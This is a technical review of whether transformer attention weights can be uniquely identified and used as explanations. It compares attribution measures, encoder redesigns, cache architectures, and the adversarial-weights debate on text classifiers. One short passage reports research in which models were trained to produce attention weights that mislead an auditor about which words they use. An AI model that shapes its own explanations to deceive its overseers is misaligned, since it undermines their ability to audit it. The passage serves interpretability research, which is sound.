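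Kobayashi and colleagues criticise effective attention for depending on text length and for treating cancellation as either complete or absent. The second criticism matters when singular values are small. For the value vectors (0, 0), (1, 0.001) and (2, 0), the attention weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an effective attention of (0, 0.6, 0.2). If the software rounds the small singular value to zero, the effective attention becomes roughly (0, 0.2, 0.4), and the third token scores higher than the second. The norm-based scores are about (0, 0.6, 0.4) with or without the rounding.

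The two methods' results agreed for the separator in BERT but not for the classification token, whose contribution Kobayashi and colleagues found to be small. The difference may be because they used a model that had not been fine-tuned, whereas Sun and Marasović trained theirs on tasks that depend on this token.

Norm-based scores don't solve the identifiability problem, however. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give the scores (0, 0.6, 0.4), and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give (0, 0.2, 0.8). Both sets of weights produce the output 1, but the second token scores higher than the third in the first case and lower in the second. The scores measure each token's contribution under the computed weights, but they don't show whether other weights would produce the same output.

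They also ignore direction. If two tokens have opposite value vectors and equal weights, both get high scores although their contributions cancel. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) corrects for this by measuring how much of each weighted value vector points in the direction of the output. The results can be negative, and they sum to one.

Cunningham and Cirone tested their measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention was generally the worst at finding the important tokens, norm-based scores were better, and contribution weights were best. They excluded tokens that receive large weights but carry little content, and they did not test effective or efficient attention.

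Contribution weights become unstable when the output is small. With the values 1 and −1 and the weights 0.51 and 0.49, the output is 0.02, and the contribution weights are 25.5 and −24.5. Contribution weights are also no more identifiable than norm-based scores. For the two sets of weights above with output 1, the contribution weights equal the norm-based scores.

### Where zero is

Most of these measures also depend on the choice of origin for the value vectors. If we add the same vector to every value, as a value bias does, we can adjust the layer's output bias to cancel the effect, leaving the model's function and attention weights unchanged. The table shows how adding 1 to every value affects the corrected weights when the raw weights are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

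| Measure | Values 0, 1, 2 | Values 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective attention | (0, 0.006, 0.012) | (0.074, 0.147, 0.221) |
| Efficient attention | (0.818, 0.333, −0.152) | (0.818, 0.333, −0.152) |
| Norm-based scores | (0, 0.01, 0.02) | (0.98, 0.02, 0.03) |
| Contribution weights | (0, 0.333, 0.667) | (0.951, 0.019, 0.029) |

Under contribution weights, the first token's share of the output rises from zero to 95 percent. Only efficient attention stays the same, because the column of ones absorbs the shift. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the output bias because they consider a fixed vector irrelevant to how tokens interact, but they include the value bias, which also adds only a fixed vector. A model without biases has a natural zero, so the problem is less pressing, although a large component shared by all value vectors can still dominate the scores.

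### Uses in 2025 and 2026

*Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) uses the same projection, but not the name Brunner and colleagues gave it. The study modifies the outputs of attention heads in a pretrained model, then calculates which attention weights would have produced the new outputs. It does this by multiplying the new outputs by the pseudoinverse of the value matrix, which gives the solution with the smallest norm. If the outputs are not modified, the result is exactly effective attention.

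According to the study, the method can be sensitive when the value matrix has a large null space. The formula also uses the values of the whole text for every row. In models that generate text, it may therefore assign weight to later tokens that the mask hides, unless one repeats the calculation for each token with only the values available to that token.

As a check, the study also searched for weights by gradient descent, for example starting from the original attention, and reports strong agreement between the two methods. But gradient descent on the output error never changes the null-space part of its starting point. With no modification, it would stay at raw attention, while the pseudoinverse would give effective attention. The two methods should therefore agree from that starting point only if the null-space part was small in the texts used.

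Norm-based measures seem to have found more use. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compares Kobayashi and colleagues' adjusted weights with raw attention as inputs for detecting made-up passages in a model's answers. Similar measures are common in research on attention sinks, tokens that, much like BERT's separator, attract a lot of weight but add little to the output. In many language models, the first token is a sink. Cunningham and Cirone report that it gets 71 percent of the attention in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but supplies 14 percent of the output. They give identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

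*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that a head can produce a negligible output either by attending to a token with a near-zero value or by attending to several tokens whose values cancel. Only the first is possible when almost all the weight is on one token. Norm-based scores are enough to detect a near-zero value, but detecting cancellation requires a measure that accounts for direction.

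In models that process images, sinks within the image fit the first case, with an exception. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in models whose layers all attend to the full input, these sinks take 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but contribute only 3 to 16 percent of the output vector's length. The exception is the sliding-window layers of Gemma 4, which can't attend to the sink in the text. In those layers, image sinks have values of ordinary size, and removing them greatly changes the output's direction.

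A small contribution may still matter. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tested the effect of setting the first token's value to zero. One test did this only in heads that give the token more than 75 percent of their attention on average, and the paper concluded that the value carries no useful content in such heads. Cunningham and Cirone shrank this value across layers 2 to 30 of the Llama model, and the model's predictions got steadily worse. They found that the first token's value tends to point away from the other tokens' values, so it offsets the combined effect of many small weights. The two results may be compatible, since a head with less than 75 percent of its attention on the first token has more small weights to offset.

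## Encoders designed to make the weights unique

Effective attention and related methods change which numbers people read without changing the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead redesigned the encoder so that fewer alternative weights exist. They proposed two variants, one with smaller keys and one with larger values.

### Small keys or large values

They start with the base transformer's encoder, which has eight heads of size 64. The first variant shortens the queries and keys, to as little as one number each, but not the values. This removes some of the alternative weights. A possible drawback is that the head then compares tokens in fewer dimensions.

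The second variant gives every head value vectors of 512 entries, the full width of the model. Concatenating the eight heads' outputs would produce 4,096 numbers per token, so the encoder adds the outputs together and multiplies the sum by a single 512 × 512 output matrix. Each head's weights are then generically unique given that head's output for up to 513 tokens, and the encoder accepts at most 512.

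The large values make the attention layer much bigger. These counts leave out bias terms:

| Parameters | Concatenated heads, values of 64 | Added heads, values of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 8,192 × key size | 8,192 × key size |
| Values | 262,144 | 2,097,152 |
| Output matrix | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Total with keys of 1 | 532,480 | 2,367,488 |
| Total with keys of 64 | 1,048,576 | 2,883,584 |

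The output matrix in the second variant is unnecessary. It multiplies the sum of the heads, so multiplying it into each head's value matrix beforehand gives exactly the same layer.

### Accuracy on ten datasets

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained classifiers with a single encoder layer from random starting values, using nine key sizes from 1 to 256 for each design. The smallest of their ten datasets, TREC, has 5,452 training questions, and the largest has 3.6 million Amazon reviews. They trained each model for 20 epochs and reported the test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The table gives some of the results in percent, with averages calculated from their figures.

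| Dataset | Heads | Keys of 1 | Keys of 64 | Keys of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | Concatenated | 88.4 | 80.3 | 75.5 |
| | Added | 88.8 | 87.7 | 82.5 |
| SNLI (entailment) | Concatenated | 67.5 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| | Added | 68.3 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Yahoo (topic) | Concatenated | 69.5 | 61.6 | 57.4 |
| | Added | 69.7 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| TREC (question type) | Concatenated | 83.6 | 78.6 | 73.7 |
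| | Added | 84.1 | 80.9 | 77.1 |
| Average of all ten | Concatenated | 83.7 | 78.8 | 76.3 |
| | Added | 83.4 | 82.3 | 80.6 |

They conclude that the more identifiable encoders lose no accuracy. With concatenated heads, keys of size 1 did better than keys of the standard size of 64 on all ten datasets. With keys of size 64, adding the heads also did better than concatenating them on all ten. The clearest exception to their conclusion is the film-review dataset SST, where added heads with keys of size 1 reached 59.9 percent and concatenated heads reached 64.3 percent.

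These figures are reported without error bars or repeated runs. On Yahoo, accuracy with added heads was 68.8 percent for a key size of 64, 64.9 for 128 and 68.3 for 256. The dip at 128 probably reflects variation between training runs, because the test set has 50,000 questions and its random sampling error is only about 0.2 points. On TREC, which has only 500 test questions, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points. Gaps of a point or two are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the 13-point fall on IMDB is hard to attribute to noise, especially since accuracy also fell on every other dataset.

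The number of parameters explains little of the difference in accuracy, although Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that added heads keep their accuracy better with large keys because they have more parameters. In their own results, concatenated heads with keys of size 256 and added heads with keys of size 32 both have exactly 2,621,440 attention parameters, but the concatenated heads average 76.3 percent accuracy and the added heads 83.3 percent. The smallest model, with concatenated heads and keys of size 1, has the highest average accuracy.

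The drop in accuracy with larger keys must come from training, because a head with large keys can reproduce one with small keys if the extra entries are set to zero. Overfitting is an obvious possible explanation for IMDB, where 17,500 reviews remained for training after the researchers set aside 30 percent for validation. It is a weaker explanation for Yahoo, where accuracy fell by 12 points despite almost a million training questions. Alternatively, the optimizer may have worked less well with large keys. Training accuracies would help to separate these explanations, but the results table gives only test accuracies. In either case, the standard encoder was a weak baseline, so matching its accuracy is not much evidence that small keys would leave accuracy unchanged in a well-trained model.

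### Only one row of weights matters in these classifiers

The classifiers base their prediction on the encoder's output for the first token. In a model with one layer, that output depends on one row of attention weights per head. For a review of 500 tokens, the other 499 rows of every head could contain any weights without changing the prediction.

This also weakens the argument for small keys. Small keys restrict the weights only because all rows share the same keys, so they don't restrict a single row. Suppose each key is a single number and the first token's query is 1. A token with the key log 0.3 then gets a weight proportional to 0.3, and any other positive weight can be produced the same way. If the token vectors are linearly independent, which requires a text of at most 512 tokens, some key matrix produces all the required keys. Shrinking the keys to one number therefore rules out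 no alternative weights for the first token's row, which is the only row that affects the prediction.

It may also explain why such small keys worked so well. If every text began with the same special token, that token's query would never change, and each score would be a fixed linear function of the other token's vector. Keys with a single number could then produce the same scores as larger keys. If the first token is an ordinary word, larger keys only let the weights depend on that word in more complicated ways, which is unlikely to help much in judging a review's sentiment.

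The SNLI results are weak evidence of how well small keys work when a model has to compare words. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, but the encoder processes the two sentences separately, and the classifier combines only the outputs for their first tokens. No head can therefore compare a word in one sentence with a word in the other. Accuracy stayed between 64.8 and 68.3 percent at the key sizes in the table, whereas the pretrained BERT models of Bhojanapalli and colleagues reached 85 percent on MNLI, a similar task with more varied texts.

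Most SNLI sentences and TREC questions are also much shorter than 65 tokens. On those texts, each attention head's weights in the standard encoder were already unique, so the redesign had no ambiguity to remove.

### Where the null space reappears

Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated their rank measurement on IMDB reviews for the variant with large values. The left null space of T contained only the zero vector for texts of up to about 380 tokens, a large improvement on 64 but short of the 512 that the design allows.

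Their explanation is that words that occur together tend to have similar vectors, so the longer the text, the more likely it is that one token's vector is a linear combination of the others. This seems plausible if the combination is only approximate, because similar vectors are rarely exactly dependent and the position vectors make even repeated words differ. But the measured rank ignores any singular value below a small fraction of the largest one. Training that greatly strengthened a few directions useful for sentiment would raise this cutoff above the singular values of weak directions. Beyond 380 tokens, then, the weights may still be unique in exact arithmetic but too sensitive to rounding to recover.

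### Adding the heads moves the ambiguity

The measurement above concerns one head's output, but the rest of the model receives only the sum of all eight heads' outputs. By the earlier count for summed heads, eight heads in a layer of width 512 have unique weights for at most 65 tokens, the same limit as for the standard encoder. At 512 tokens, each token has 8 × 511 = 4,088 free weights in both designs. The layer's output fixes 512 of them and leaves 3,576 undetermined.

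In the standard encoder, one can separate the heads' contributions, but many sets of weights can produce the same contribution when the text is long. If the encoder instead uses high-dimensional value vectors and sums the heads' outputs, each contribution determines its weights, but one can't recover the individual contributions from the sum.

For a 512-token input, the layer's output would determine the attention weights uniquely only if the layer had a single head with value vectors of at least 511 entries, or eight heads and a width of at least 4,088. Bhardwaj and colleagues define identifiability by a head's output, so their claim is correct under that definition, and anyone running the model can record each head's output separately.

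The experiments also don't test whether unique weights are better explanations, for example whether words with large weights matter more to the prediction. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### The case for larger heads

Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite a year earlier. They were concerned about the low-rank bottleneck, where a head whose keys have few dimensions can't produce every pattern of attention. Suppose keys are single numbers and three tokens have the keys 1, 2 and 3. A token's scores are its query times these keys, so the highest score goes to the first or third token, or all three tie, and no query can give the second token more weight than both of the others.

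"Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models" proposes setting the head size to the length of the text, regardless of the number of heads. It also proves that a layer with more heads of this fixed size can compute functions that no standard layer of the same width can, because the heads in a standard layer must get smaller as their number grows.

Their experiments used pretrained models with 24 layers, and here larger heads helped. With eight heads and a width of 512, increasing the head size from 32 to 256 raised the F1 score on SQuAD from 88.5 to 90.3 and accuracy on MNLI from 82.5 to 83.9 percent. Both gains are several times larger than the reported error bars. However, the queries and values grew along with the keys, and the model grew from 130 to 218 million parameters. Like the one-layer classifiers, this experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the keys.

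Bhojanapalli and colleagues set the head size to the length of the text. Although this was not their aim, it gives the value vectors enough dimensions for each head's weights to be generically unique given that head's own output. Adding heads, however, reduces the maximum text length at which the whole layer's weights can be unique given the summed output. With heads of size 128, going from 8 heads to 32 raised the SQuAD score from 89.6 to 90.95 but lowered this limit from 65 tokens to 17.

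A similar conflict arises for parameters. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* points out that heads whose keys are single numbers have the smallest share of redundant parameters but also the least expressive power.

Later work partly supports both sides. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) shows that small keys handicap transformers on in-context regression, which means estimating a function from examples in the input. Across a range of model sizes, transformers could not learn this task unless the head size was nearly as large as the input vectors.

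On the other hand, the keys of trained language models seem to contain a lot of redundancy. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing half of the key heads in Llama 3.1 8B with linear reconstructions lowered accuracy on the maths test GSM8K by 1.97 points, compared with 4.30 points for half of the value heads.

The method used to shrink the keys also matters. *RACE* (2026) reports results for a method called Thin Keys, Full Values, which cut the keys of Qwen2.5 7B from 128 entries to 64 and left the values unchanged. The resulting model had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 51.0 and an average benchmark accuracy of 46.7 percent. With another method that used the same key and value sizes, perplexity was 10.0 and average accuracy was 65.8 percent.

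### Key and value sizes in current models

Recent language models often give keys and values different sizes, or use one vector for both, mainly to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text.

In DeepSeek's latent attention, all heads compute their keys and values from one small stored vector per token, and the keys have an extra part for rotary position encoding. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) lists a head size of 128 and an extra part of 64 for Kimi-VL, which uses the same kind of attention. These add up to 192, which matches DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports 192 entries for the keys and 128 for the values.

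These keys are larger than the values, whereas in the first redesign they were smaller. The extra part has a purpose unrelated to identifiability, but it weakens the constraint that the keys place on the weights. By the earlier count for heads with a causal mask, keys with 192 entries can produce practically any weights on texts of up to 385 tokens.

The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) go further. Each cached vector, or entry, has 512 numbers and serves as both key and value for every head in the layer. An entry in the main cache summarises several tokens. For each new token, some layers of the smaller model, V4-Flash, select 512 of these entries and add 128 uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens, so a row has 640 weights. The larger V4-Pro selects 1,024, which gives 1,152 weights per row. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of that of its predecessor,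 V3.2.

The weights in these models also don't sum to one, because each head adds a learned constant to the softmax's denominator. This lets the total weight fall close to zero. Without a fixed sum, the weights have to satisfy one fewer equation, so a head with values of size 512 has a limit of 512 entries instead of 513. The next table compares the limits when any positive weights count as alternatives. The limits for the V4 models are in entries, not tokens.

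| Model | Width | Heads | Value size | Limit from one head's output | Limit from the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 512 | 8 | 64 | 65 | 65 |
| Encoder with added heads | 512 | 8 | 512 | 513 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 129 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 64 | 512 | 512 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 128 | 512 | 512 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5,120 | 64 | 512 | 512 | 80 |

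The last row uses the sizes given in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) for a model from September 2026, assuming that the model keeps the learned constant. The model stores 890 bytes per token in its main cache, about a quarter of what V4-Flash stores. Its heads are eight times as large as those of the base transformer, but the limit for the whole layer is only slightly higher.

The output can determine the weights if the alternatives have to come from the model's own queries. When keys and values are the same fixed vectors, two queries that give the same output also give the same weights, however long the text is. The learned constant doesn't affect this, because it acts like an extra token with a zero vector and a constant score. A V4 head's output therefore matches only one set of the weights that some query could produce, even for a row of 640 or 1,152 entries.

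The same restriction helps with the sum of the heads. V4-Flash computes a token's 64 queries from a single vector of 1,024 numbers. If only that vector can vary, the layer has 1,024 unknowns and 4,096 output numbers, so comparing the two numbers no longer shows that other weights exist. It doesn't prove uniqueness either, since some very different vector might give the same output.

Even unique weights would be hard to interpret in these layers. In one type of layer, an entry combines the vectors of eight neighbouring tokens, and in another it combines 128. The model computes a separate mixture for each of the 512 numbers in the entry, so a weight on an entry doesn't translate into a weight on any particular token. The upper half of V4.1-Flash doesn't have this problem, because each entry there stands for one token.

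Google's Gemma 4 also reuses keys as values in the layers that attend to the whole text, except in its two smallest models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says this shrinks the cache for those layers by 37.5 percent. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) explains the figure. In the 31-billion-parameter model, the key is the 512-number value multiplied by fixed weights, with 128 of its entries then rotated according to the token's position. So the model can store 640 numbers per token instead of 1,024.

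That rotation makes the output less informative about the weights. In Gemma 4 the value stays unrotated, so the key is a different function of the value at each position. On texts longer than 513 tokens, two queries might therefore give the same output with different weights. DeepSeek-V4 avoids this by using the rotated vector as both key and value, then correcting the position in the head's output.

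Two research designs take a similar approach by linking keys to values. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) ties keys to values to save memory, partly because earlier studies found that keys vary in few directions. *Keyless Attention* (2026) drops the key matrix and scores queries directly against the values through a learned matrix, which halves the cache. Without rotary encoding, each key is then a fixed linear function of its value. If the values are held fixed, each head's output therefore again determines its weights among those that some query could produce.

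*More Value per Key* (2026) proposes using fewer sets of keys than sets of values. A model that attends only to the highest-scoring tokens has to read every key to find them but only a few values, so reading the keys limits how fast it can generate text.

Sharing keys across heads was proposed for speed, but it also reduces the number of alternative weights that give the same output. For a text of 128 tokens and eight heads of size 64, without a mask, the weights each head can produce with its own keys can vary in 4,032 directions without changing its output, for a total of 32,256. If all eight heads share one set of keys, moving a key changes the scores in every head, and the total is 4,032. The weights are still not unique for texts longer than 65 tokens.

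## Replacing the weights of trained text classifiers

Much of the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions comes from experiments on text classifiers. Researchers took a trained model, replaced the weights it had computed for a text, and checked whether the prediction changed.

Most of the models used a BiLSTM, and none were transformers. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text one token at a time in both directions and produces a vector for each token, called its hidden state. One attention layer then computed a single row of weights for the whole text and used it to average the hidden states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The hidden states therefore play the role of the value vectors.

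### Shuffled and adversarial weights

For *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven two-class datasets. These contain film reviews (IMDB and the shorter SST), news articles (AG News), newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), tweets about drug side effects, and hospital discharge summaries (Diabetes and Anemia). They also used SNLI and several question-answering tasks.

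In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the prediction and the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. On IMDB, with a BiLSTM encoder, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. A BiLSTM's hidden states mix in information from surrounding words. With a simpler encoder, in which each token's vector depends only on its own word, the correlation with the gradients rose to about 0.65. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found these comparisons convincing and objected only to the experiments with replaced weights.

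In one of those experiments, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the hidden states fixed. The prediction often hardly changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few tokens. For one negative film review, the model's probability of a positive label was 0.01, and the median change after shuffling was 0.006.

In the other experiment, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but give nearly the same prediction. They measured the change in prediction by total variation distance, which for two classes is the absolute change in the probability of either class, and allowed a change of up to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They compared sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical weights and reaches its maximum of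 about 0.69 when no token has weight in both sets. For example, the JSD between (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) is about 0.09.

For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum distance from the original weights. In the negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was 0.01 in both cases. Jain and Wallace concluded that presenting the original weights as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

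### One score from many hidden states

Different attention weights can lead to the same prediction in two ways. They may produce the same average of the hidden states, as in the null-space theorem, or they may produce different averages that still lead to the same prediction.

Suppose three tokens have the hidden states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that their weighted average determines the weights. The final layer adds the first entry of the average to twice the second. With the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the average is (0.6, 0.2) and the score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. With (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the average is (0.2, 0.4) and the score is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The classifier therefore outputs a probability of 0.73 in both cases.

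Because the final layer is linear up to this last step, the score is the weighted average of the scores that the tokens would get on their own, here 0, 1 and 2. The prediction therefore fixes one of the n − 1 free numbers in a row and leaves n − 2 undetermined, as does the output of a head whose values have a single entry. If there are two tokens with different scores, the prediction determines their weights, but with three or more tokens, other weights generally give exactly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar point about IMDB, where the model reduces an average of 179 tokens to one number. At that length, 177 of the 178 free numbers are undetermined.

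The null-space theorem explains little of this. Jain and Wallace used a bidirectional network with a hidden size of 128, which normally means hidden states of 256 numbers. The weighted average of these states then generically determines the attention weights for texts of up to 257 tokens. Texts average 19 tokens in SST, 36 in AG News, 115 in 20 Newsgroups and 179 in IMDB. Only the discharge summaries, at around 2,000 tokens, are far above the limit.

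The tolerance of 0.01 allows still more alternatives, particularly when the classifier is confident. At a probability of 0.5, the score can move by only 0.04 in either direction, but at 0.01, any score below about −3.9 is within the tolerance. If every token in a text has a score below −3.9 on its own, every set of weights passes the test.

This may not be rare, because each hidden state of a BiLSTM can carry information about the whole text. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) describe an analysis from *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) in which all input tokens had roughly the same influence on the prediction. In such a model, shifting weight from some tokens to others makes little difference to the prediction.

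Some weights can be identifiable even if the whole row is not. Suppose one token has a score of 10, all the others have −2, and the text's score is 4. The high-scoring token must then have a weight of 0.5, because 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, but the other half can be spread over the remaining tokens in any way. With a tolerance of 0.01 in the probability, the high-scoring token's weight must still lie between 0.46 and 0.57.

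Something like this probably happened with the Diabetes dataset. For patients whom the model classified as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the predictions a lot, and the search found no very different weights. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words were strong evidence of the diagnosis and regarded the case as an exception.

With more classes, there is also less freedom to change the attention weights without changing the prediction. Keeping the same prediction means matching one probability when there are two classes, two when there are three, and possibly many more when a question has many candidate answers. This may be why, as Wiegreffe and Pinter noted, shuffling the weights had a much larger effect on question answering about CNN articles.

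### Weights the model would not produce

The main objection to these experiments is that nobody showed a trained model would compute the replacement weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that the attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the rest of the model. Replacing the weights separately for each text bypasses this computation. *Attention is not Explanation* concedes that the adversarial weights might be unlikely given the trained attention layer's parameters. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi and colleagues, 2019) adds that people would never rely on weights that the model doesn't produce.

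Wiegreffe and Pinter require a single model that produces the alternative weights on every text. Bhardwaj and colleagues set a weaker condition for producible weights, because theirs concerns only one text.

For these classifiers, the weaker condition rules out almost no attention weights. If the scores before the softmax are dot products between the hidden states and one learned query of 256 numbers, then for any positive weights on a text of up to 256 tokens, there is generically a query that produces them. So some query can produce almost any adversarial weights on a typical IMDB review, though different reviews may need different queries.

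The restriction comes from using the same query for all texts. Two reviews of 179 tokens have 356 free weights between them, more than the 256 numbers in the query. Each review also adds a condition, since its prediction must stay the same. With more than 256 reviews, there are more conditions than unknowns, so there may be no other query that gives the same predictions. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews, so if the encoder and final layer stay fixed and the predictions must match exactly, the weights on the whole dataset may be unique, even though each review alone allows many other weights. The additive attention in the main experiments has more parameters than a single query, but their number is also fixed.

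Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection was that attention need only provide an explanation, not the only possible one. If the explanation only has to be plausible to a reader, the existence of other plausible explanations is not a problem. But they accepted that uniqueness is a reasonable requirement if the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its prediction.

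### Uniform weights and different seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested how much the classifiers needed learned weights. They retrained the models on six of the datasets with every token's weight fixed at 1/n and compared F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. On SST, AG News and 20 Newsgroups, it fell by less than 0.01.

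Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and left the two news datasets out of their later tests. Their result shows that a classifier can do well on these tasks without learned attention weights. It doesn't show that a model trained with learned weights ignores them, because the model with uniform weights had its own encoder, which was trained to work with an even average of the token representations.

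To see how much weights vary by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were similar across models on SST, but on Diabetes they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis, so Wiegreffe and Pinter found the adversarial weights there less impressive. One can also read this variation as evidence for Jain and Wallace, since ordinary training produced quite different weights without a search for them. But the eight models had different hidden states, so their weights are not alternatives for the same hidden states.

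### Training a model to use different weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models to address their own objection. The training rewarded each new model for matching the original model's predictions and for having different attention weights, and a parameter set the balance between the two. The table gives F1 scores, with the average JSD from the original weights in brackets.

| Dataset | Original model | Uniform weights | Adversary at moderate distance | Adversary at large distance |
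|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 (0.409) | 0.690 (0.646) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 (0.481) | 0.895 (0.666) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 (0.514) | 0.811 (0.653) |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 (0.405) | 0.888 (0.691) |

At moderate distances, the adversaries were about as accurate as the original models. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that this supports the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but they called the effect found by changing each text's weights separately "a considerable exaggeration". For the same distance between weights, their trained adversaries changed the predictions more than the separate changes did.

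However, that comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained models. On IMDB, a model was trained to imitate the original's predictions, with no reward for different weights, and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.011 on average. Retraining alone thus exceeded the 0.01 difference that Jain and Wallace allowed. The IMDB adversary whose weights were almost as far as possible from the original's also had a higher F1 score than the model with uniform weights.

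The models trained only to imitate predictions ended up with weights fairly close to the original ones, with an average JSD of 0.04 to 0.10, although other weights would have worked about as well. Tutek and Šnajder criticised the adversarial training because an adversary that has to repeat the original model's mistakes will tend to use the same patterns in the data, and therefore similar weights. They also noted that a high JSD could mean either that the new weights are misleading or that they are a second valid explanation.

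An adversary of this kind is a new model with its own encoder. The encoder can change the values that attention averages, whereas the proofs about attention alone assume that the values are a fixed linear function of the tokens. It could, for example, write the same summary of the text into every hidden state. The weighted average would then equal that summary whatever the weights were, so changing the weights would not change the prediction for any text. If the encoder is flexible enough, even knowing the model's prediction for every possible text therefore does not identify the weights.

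Pruthi and colleagues trained models to keep attention away from words the models were not supposed to use, so that their real weights could deceive an auditor. The objection that a model would never compute the misleading weights does not apply here, because these models do compute them.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained adversary failed to produce different weights for question answering and natural language inference, so the paper's tests used adversarial weights only for classification.

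### Reusing the weights in a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the adversarial weights were as useful as the original ones. They trained a small network that computes each token's vector from that token alone and averages the vectors with weights fixed in advance. If the fixed weights pick out informative words, this network should classify well.

With the original model's weights, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.905 on IMDB, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights, 0.863 with uniform weights, and only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. On SST, it reached 0.592 with the adversary's weights and 0.812 with uniform weights. The exception was Anemia, where it did as well with the adversary's weights as with the original ones (0.932 and 0.931), perhaps partly because the two sets of weights were closer to each other than on the other datasets.

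This is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on informative words, which the adversaries often failed to do. It is weaker evidence about which weights describe a model's own computation. If the adversary's encoder moved the information in "waste" to the position of "was", a large weight on "was" would correctly show where the final layer got its input, but it would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was" at that position.

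### Naim and Asher's rerun

Naim and Asher repeated the adversarial experiment on IMDB, AG News, SST and 20 Newsgroups with Wiegreffe and Pinter's architecture. They wanted to show that converting the original and adversarial weights to efficient attention, the projection that keeps the head's output and the sum of the weights, makes them the same.

Naim and Asher first checked whether replacing the original weights with efficient attention changes the predictions. The root-mean-square difference between the two sets of predictions was 0.02 or 0.03 on every dataset, but would be zero in exact arithmetic. They attribute the difference to calculation errors, which must have been much larger than ordinary rounding errors.

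They then compared the efficient attention of the original and adversarial models using two distances. The normalised distance divides the Euclidean length of the difference between two rows by the sum of their Euclidean lengths. It is 0 for identical rows, 0.39 for (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and 0.71 for two rows of equal Euclidean length with no token in common.

| Dataset | Agreement of predictions (r²) | Wasserstein distance after projection | Normalised distance after projection |
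|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.99 | 0.0047 | 0.33 |
| AG News | 0.99 | 0.0066 | 0.15 |
| SST | 0.94 | 0.0288 | 0.29 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.64 | 0.0236 | 0.70 |

Naim and Asher call the Wasserstein distances negligible and conclude that the two kinds of weights have the same projection. The normalised distances, which they give in an appendix, contradict this. On 20 Newsgroups, the projected rows differ about as much as rows with no token in common. This is partly because the adversary matched the original predictions badly there, which Naim and Asher attribute to the small dataset. But on IMDB the predictions agreed almost perfectly, and the distance was still 0.33.

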